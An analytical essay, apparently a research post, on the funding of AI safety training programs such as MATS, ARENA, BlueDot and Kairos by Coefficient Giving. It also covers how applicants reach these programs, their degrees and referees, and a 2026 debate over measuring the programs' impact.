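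The headings changed again when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The capacity-building work is now split between an AI fund and a fund for other catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving said the team's members, structure and work had not changed. The fund for other catastrophic risks, described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, covers grants that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Training programs can apply to the AI fund through a call for projects that help people prepare for transformative AI.

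Longterm Wiki's copies of the grant records list the 2023 ARENA grant and the 2024 MATS extension grant under the new AI fund's name. Some training grants have therefore moved from an AI heading to a community heading and back, while mostly the same people decided on them. Kairos still used the capacity-building team's old name when thanking it for the $50 million.

### Does one main funder make the programs dependent?

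A program that gets most of its money from one foundation has to satisfy that foundation to stay the same size. Besides accepting or rejecting proposals, Coefficient's grantmakers sometimes decide that an organisation ought to exist, find a founder for it and help it start, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Kairos thanked the grantmakers for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". This is unusually direct evidence of influence because it comes from a recipient that was pleased with the arrangement.

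To speed up its grantmaking, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training, slightly more than in all of 2025. But if one or two people misjudge a program, there may be no other funder large enough to make up for the mistake. Coefficient also doesn't publish its evaluations of the programs, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement.

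The usual reply to concerns about funder influence is that paying for someone's training does not determine what they believe. The published grant descriptions list general purposes, such as research mentorship or machine learning skills, and none mentions a requirement that participants support effective altruism. Many fellows probably never find out who paid their stipend. Agreement between a program and its funder is also weak evidence of influence, since Coefficient chooses programs that already share its concerns. For example, MATS selected for commitment to alignment from the start, when its grant was only $195,000.

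This reply is convincing about participants' beliefs but less so about organisations' plans. Coefficient can affect how many people a program trains, in what subjects and for which jobs, without asking participants about their views. When Kairos decided to put more effort into recruiting generalists as well as researchers, it changed who would benefit from its programs. Kairos gave its own reasons, including a shortage of generalists, so the funder's part in the decision is unclear.

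Defenders also point out that the programs had little choice. *Closing the LTFF* recalls that few others were making grants for AI safety in 2017. In 2026 the Coefficient grantmaker wrote that some organisations were trying to find other donors, but that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". This shortage is a good reason to doubt that the programs chose Coefficient out of loyalty to effective altruism. They still depend on it, however, and an organisation with nowhere else to go is in a weaker position to refuse its funder's advice.

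More donors would make the programs less dependent on Coefficient, but not necessarily less dependent on effective altruism. A grant from the Transformative AI Fund, for example, still comes from within the movement. Money from AI companies or their employees would be a bigger change, but it could create a different conflict of interest, since those companies hire many of the alumni and some fellows study the companies' models.

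Savings and long grants also give some protection. MATS Research ended 2024 with about $3.4 million in net assets, enough for 14 months at that year's rate of spending, though it has since expanded. Kairos has two years of funding, and BlueDot's 2025 grant covers three. Funding for both organisations should therefore run out around 2028, and by then they may also be able to apply for the money expected from AI companies' employees.

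## How applicants since 2023 reach the programs

Grant records show who paid for the programs, but there is much less public information about how applicants found them. The most direct evidence comes from MATS, which had collected 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" by May 2023. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) charted the answers and wrote that fellows "generally come from AI safety and EA communities".

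The text names MATS's main advertising channels but gives no percentages. The channels were word of mouth, AI safety Slack groups, LessWrong, the EA Forum, and the job boards run by 80,000 Hours and by the course that became BlueDot's.

The chart covers people who filled in an interest form for summer 2023, not the 60 fellows who took part in the main research phase. Kidd's description also combines AI safety and effective altruism, so it doesn't show how many people had any tie to the movement. The answers partly reflect where MATS chose to publicize the program, since people were less likely to hear of it elsewhere.

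MATS had chosen those places deliberately. Critics worried that training programs were growing the field too fast and producing people who would make AI more powerful, and in 2023 MATS regarded recruiting among insiders as a safeguard. Kidd replied that MATS designed its outreach to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. It also paid much less than an industry internship and expected fellows to know as much as someone who had finished the Cambridge course, which Redwood's bootcamp had not required.

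The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported some early MATS fellows, has roughly estimated where about 200 of its own applications came from. It attributed 50–60% to the effective altruism community, in which it included the EA Forum, local groups, events and personal connections. Programs such as MATS and GovAI accounted for 10–15%, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours together for 5–10%, and online searches for less than 5%. The estimate uses the name "SERI-MATS", so it probably dates from around 2023.

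Even this breakdown depends on which sources count as effective altruist. Moving LessWrong and 80,000 Hours into that category would raise its share to 55–70%. People who apply to an effective altruist fund are also more likely to know the movement than people who apply for a fellowship, so the programs' own shares may well have been lower.

### Advertising to outsiders

MATS began advertising more widely for its summer 2023 cohort. It posted on Twitter, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, mentioned the program on YouTube and TikTok. MATS also did more outreach to AI safety student groups, which had recently grown. In a comment on the May 2023 post, Kidd wrote that MATS had expected the wider advertising to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from the new sources.

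He wrote this while applications were still open and promised updated statistics once they closed. The summary of Rocket, Gil and colleagues' *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* describes fellows' education and what they would otherwise have done that summer, but not how they found the program. MATS received slightly fewer applications the following winter, so the new publicity does not seem to have started a lasting surge.

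MATS also wanted more senior researchers. About 10% of its fellows were postdocs, and Kidd hoped to increase that share. But MATS relied on the wider AI safety community to reach senior researchers, and he doubted the community was doing so adequately.

Academic mailing lists are one way applicants have reached the programs. MATS advertised its winter 2023-24 program on a list for computational linguists. It used the same list for summer 2026, when Eric Dhan of MATS asked readers to share the call and wrote, "We'd love to reach as many people as possible". Three years earlier, MATS had described its narrow outreach as a way to avoid attracting the wrong people.

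The link in Dhan's message contained a tag naming the mailing list, which would let MATS count visitors from the list to its application page. The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast that MATS sponsored, also gave listeners a special link. MATS therefore probably knows more about which advertisements work than it has published. Its overview of its 31 analyses of selection includes findings about tests, grades, references and returning applicants, but none of the main findings is about how people heard of the program.

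MATS has kept its old recruitment channels while adding new ones. It advertised the summer 2026 round on the EA Forum and said it welcomed talented people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook". The effective altruism opportunities board listed the same round as *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. A doctoral student who was also an effective altruist could have seen the call in four or five places but had to choose one on the application form.

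The growth in applications to BlueDot is another sign that newcomers are arriving from outside effective altruism. In September 2025, Kidd, citing Josh Landes, reported that applications were growing 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 applications would become about 22,000 in two years. The effective altruism movement is too small to supply that growth for long, just as it is too small to account for GovAI's 18,000 applications.

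Some of the growth may be repeat applications, though, because BlueDot began running its courses monthly in 2025.

### First contact and last contact

A person's first contact is where they first came across AI safety, and their last contact is whatever sent them to a particular application form. The question "How did you hear about us?" measures last contact, which can give a very different picture of a cohort than first contact does.

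Take an invented example of 100 fellows. Forty say they heard of the program through an effective altruist channel, 30 through BlueDot and 30 from a professor. By last contact, 40% came through effective altruism. Now suppose that 15 of the people who named BlueDot and 10 of those who named a professor had first met the subject in an effective altruist group. By first contact, the share is:

(40 + 15 + 10) / 100 = 65%

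This assumes that the 40 who named an effective altruist channel also started in the movement. Some might have read about AI risk in a newspaper and only later found the EA Forum. If 12 of them had, the first-contact share would fall to 53%. Counting BlueDot as an effective altruist channel because of its origins would put the last-contact share at 70%, and a program could truthfully publish any of these percentages.

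Many applicants have had several contacts with the same program. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. They must have heard of both MATS and AI safety before seeing the advertisement that prompted them to reapply. The form did not ask which earlier round they had applied to, so their answers alone don't show how many had already found MATS in 2023.

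MATS's application form asked applicants whether they had taken a structured course or joined a research program in AI safety, and then which ones. The answers could have recorded an earlier step in their route to MATS, but MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the form swapped the two sets of follow-up questions by mistake.

The detailed answers are reliable only for applicants who said they had done both a course and a research program. These applicants are further into the field than most, so using their answers to estimate how many applicants came through BlueDot would be misleading. MATS could get a much better estimate from a later round with a corrected form.

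In the 2014 EA Survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, a share that has since fallen to single digits. The share who first heard of it through local and university groups rose from 3% in 2015 to about 8%, and the share for 80,000 Hours grew even more. The survey misses people who enter AI safety without joining the movement, but ten years of answers to the same question show a change that one chart from 2023 could not.

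### Degrees and jobs

Applicants' education and work history are indirect evidence of how they reach the programs. If more applicants have doctorates or established careers, more of them could have learned about AI safety in a university department or at work.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education levels of everyone who completed an application in five cohorts. The last column below shows the total for each row.

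| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024-25) | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025-26) | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts. Between summer 2024 and summer 2025, the number of doctoral-level applicants increased from about 240 to 390, while the number at bachelor's level stayed at about 520. Nearly all the growth in applications that year came from people with more advanced education.

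The apparent drop in the doctoral-level share to 8% in summer 2026 is probably an error. That row adds up to only 75%, leaving about 550 applicants unaccounted for, and the analysis omits people with no recorded education level. If all of them were at doctoral level, the true share would be 33%. MATS had redesigned its application that year, so the analysis may have missed some of the new answers.

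According to MATS, the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has "shrunk modestly", but in its own table the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share rose for four cohorts and then dropped by 20 percentage points, which is more than a modest decline.

The trend toward more academic backgrounds is less clear among the people MATS accepts. According to Rocket and colleagues, 13% of fellows had a doctorate in summer 2023. The following winter, 10% did. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15% had a doctorate and about 20% had no bachelor's degree, compared with the 10% who were undergraduates in 2023. The median fellow was 27, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. MATS may be drawing from a wider range of people.

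ARENA's participants changed more between rounds. The fourth round, in 2024, had 33 participants, and ten of them had worked as software engineers for more than four years. Four had a doctorate, although another passage in the report on that round includes people still studying for one in that four. For 55% of participants, a bachelor's was the highest degree. In the fifth round, in 2025, 11 of the 28 participants held or were pursuing doctorates in technical fields, and only four were full-time engineers.

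ARENA's participants are a poor guide to who was applying, because the groups were small and ARENA had selected them. The participants appeared to shift from engineers to academics in about seven months. Eight of the 28 in the fifth round were already alignment researchers, and four had published work on AI safety. One participant with a doctorate in neuroscience had already been working on alignment for a year, so the degree alone doesn't show that they came from outside the movement.

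Some participants did come from outside. One person in ARENA's fourth round described themselves as "an outsider to the field" who had no connections. ARENA's sections on selection give participants' jobs, degrees and countries but not how they heard of the program, so it is hard to say how typical this person was.

Surveys of what fellows would otherwise have done show, as their degrees do, that many could have had ordinary technical careers. In summer 2023, 41% of MATS fellows said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company. The next winter, Rocket and colleagues found that 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. The drop may be due to the wording, since fellows could give several answers in the first survey but only the most likely one in the second. We can't tell from these answers whether fellows first heard about AI safety at work.

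### Who vouches for applicants

Applicants' references give a better view of their professional contacts. MATS let each applicant for summer 2026 name up to two referees and used an AI system to sort them by type. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants. The table compares all of them with the 189 who were on at least one research stream's list of preferred candidates. The percentages are calculated from MATS's counts, and the rows overlap because an applicant could have two kinds of referee.

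| Type of referee | All applicants | Applicants ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| University AI or machine learning | 772 (35%) | 87 (46%) |
| Other science or engineering at a university | 444 (20%) | 43 (23%) |
| AI or machine learning company | 324 (15%) | 33 (17%) |
| AI safety organisation | 250 (11%) | 49 (26%) |

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation did unusually well. But by 2026, about three-quarters of the applicants whom streams wanted had no such referee, while nearly half had one from university AI research.

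This is some of the best evidence that MATS now draws heavily on universities. It is weaker evidence about effective altruism, because a supervisor is usually the best judge of a student's research, whether or not the student runs an effective altruist group. Some professors also work on AI safety, and MATS's categories would put them under universities. MATS rejected most of the 412 applicants with no classified referee early, before many of them had to provide a referee.

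### Whether new fellows know the old arguments

If fewer fellows have come through effective altruism, fewer may know its arguments about existential risk. In 2025 someone who hires for Lightcone claimed that this was true of MATS fellows, and that by the end of a recent program half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. They thought these fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones but would contribute less to the field.

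Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience, but he accepted that the average fellow probably spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He thought this was good because most mentors wanted people who could carry out research. MATS had repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but few fellows took much interest.

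Neither of them had tested what fellows knew. Even if the critic was right, recruitment might not be the cause, because mentors who want strong engineers will choose different people from the same pool. Fellows who know little can also still care about AI risk. In winter 2023-24, mentors rated the median fellow's commitment to reducing it at 8 out of 10, according to Kidd's comment on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. They rated 85% of fellows at 6 or higher, where 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated by the risk but might leave if the work became too inconvenient.

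Those ratings predate the cohorts the critic had in mind, and mentors have an interest in thinking well of people they chose. Still, the ratings are some evidence that MATS's move towards experimental work had not, by then, filled the program with people who didn't care about safety.

### The 2026 debate over whether the programs work

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training and fellowship programs and posted the results on the EA Forum. The programs included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR, Talos, Horizon and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who had not taken part. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys supporting their claims about careers, and only one gave the full cost per successful outcome.

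As with BlueDot's study of its 2022 course, this leaves open how many of the careers would have happened anyway. Rocket and colleagues report that 35% of the MATS alumni they surveyed would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor cited a similar figure, 30%, and argued that people this motivated were the most likely to have entered alignment research without MATS. MATS might be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training.

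The auditor proposed a method called regression discontinuity, which compares fellowship applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off for a place. Public profiles would show what share of each group was working full time on AI safety 18 months later, and any jump in that share at the cut-off would count as the program's effect. 80,000 Hours could use the same comparison to test its advising calls.

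The method assumes that small differences in score are mostly luck. The auditor supported this with a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and revised with hindsight. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

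Several readers saw problems with a comparison at the cut-off. An organiser at ML4Good said it would miss the three best participants in a group of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor replied that the best applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program might make more difference to people near the cut-off. This is plausible but unproven, since a good mentor might instead help the best people most.

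Small cohorts are a harder problem. If a round has 30 people and only a few are close to the cut-off, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. The auditor suggested combining data from several programs, which would give a more reliable average but less information about any one program.

#### Kidd's replies

Kidd answered many of the criticisms and pointed to MATS's alumni survey. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The figure combines two different degrees of confidence, and the survey had a 46% response rate, according to the audit.

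A newer survey, from late 2025, has similar limits. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. When asked how the program had helped, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three would matter most to people who arrived without contacts in the field, but the published results do not separate them from other respondents.

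Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He thought they might be better than an independent study, because Coefficient employs most of the leading evaluators in AI safety. Another participant objected that a grantmaker tries to choose the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a program changed. Kidd then said he would prefer to have a capable independent team evaluate MATS, rather than his own staff or a funder, and would pay for one if that did not create a conflict of interest.

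Outsiders do not know whether these investigations compared fellows with rejected applicants or asked how people came to apply. Someone who runs a funding platform urged Coefficient to publish its estimates for grants above $10 million, since its staff had presumably already done the work.

Another reader suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and then track what happened to all of them. Kidd had good reasons to refuse. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so they might leave if MATS assigned people to them. The most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he believed that advanced AI might arrive too soon to waste a cohort on the experiment.

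None of this is an objection to the auditor's original proposal, which would study applicants MATS has already accepted or rejected and would not change any admissions decisions. The study would need some care with privacy, because people gave their details only to apply. The auditor recommended asking future applicants for permission on the application form.

The audit quickly led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a cost per outcome. It had no comparison group yet, but ML4Good said it would try to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

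#### What a comparison could show about recruitment

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants could also help explain what effective altruism contributes. Suppose, in another invented example, that 70% of MATS fellows work in AI safety 18 months later, whether they came from effective altruist groups or university departments. Suppose also that among applicants who narrowly missed a place, 60% of those from effective altruist groups work in AI safety, but only 30% of those from university departments. MATS would then have raised the chance of working in the field by 10 percentage points for people from effective altruist groups and by 40 for people from university departments.

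Even an accurate count of where MATS fellows come from can't show which groups rely on the program to enter the field. If effective altruists would mostly enter without MATS, the program would do more good by recruiting elsewhere. If instead people from universities would mostly enter on their own, MATS would matter most to effective altruists.

MATS is well placed to find out how applicants reach the programs, because it rejects about 2,000 people a round and already asks applicants about their experience. During the debate, Kidd asked what further data would be useful. He could start by reporting the answers to "How did you hear about us?" for every cohort since 2023, with accepted and rejected applicants shown separately.
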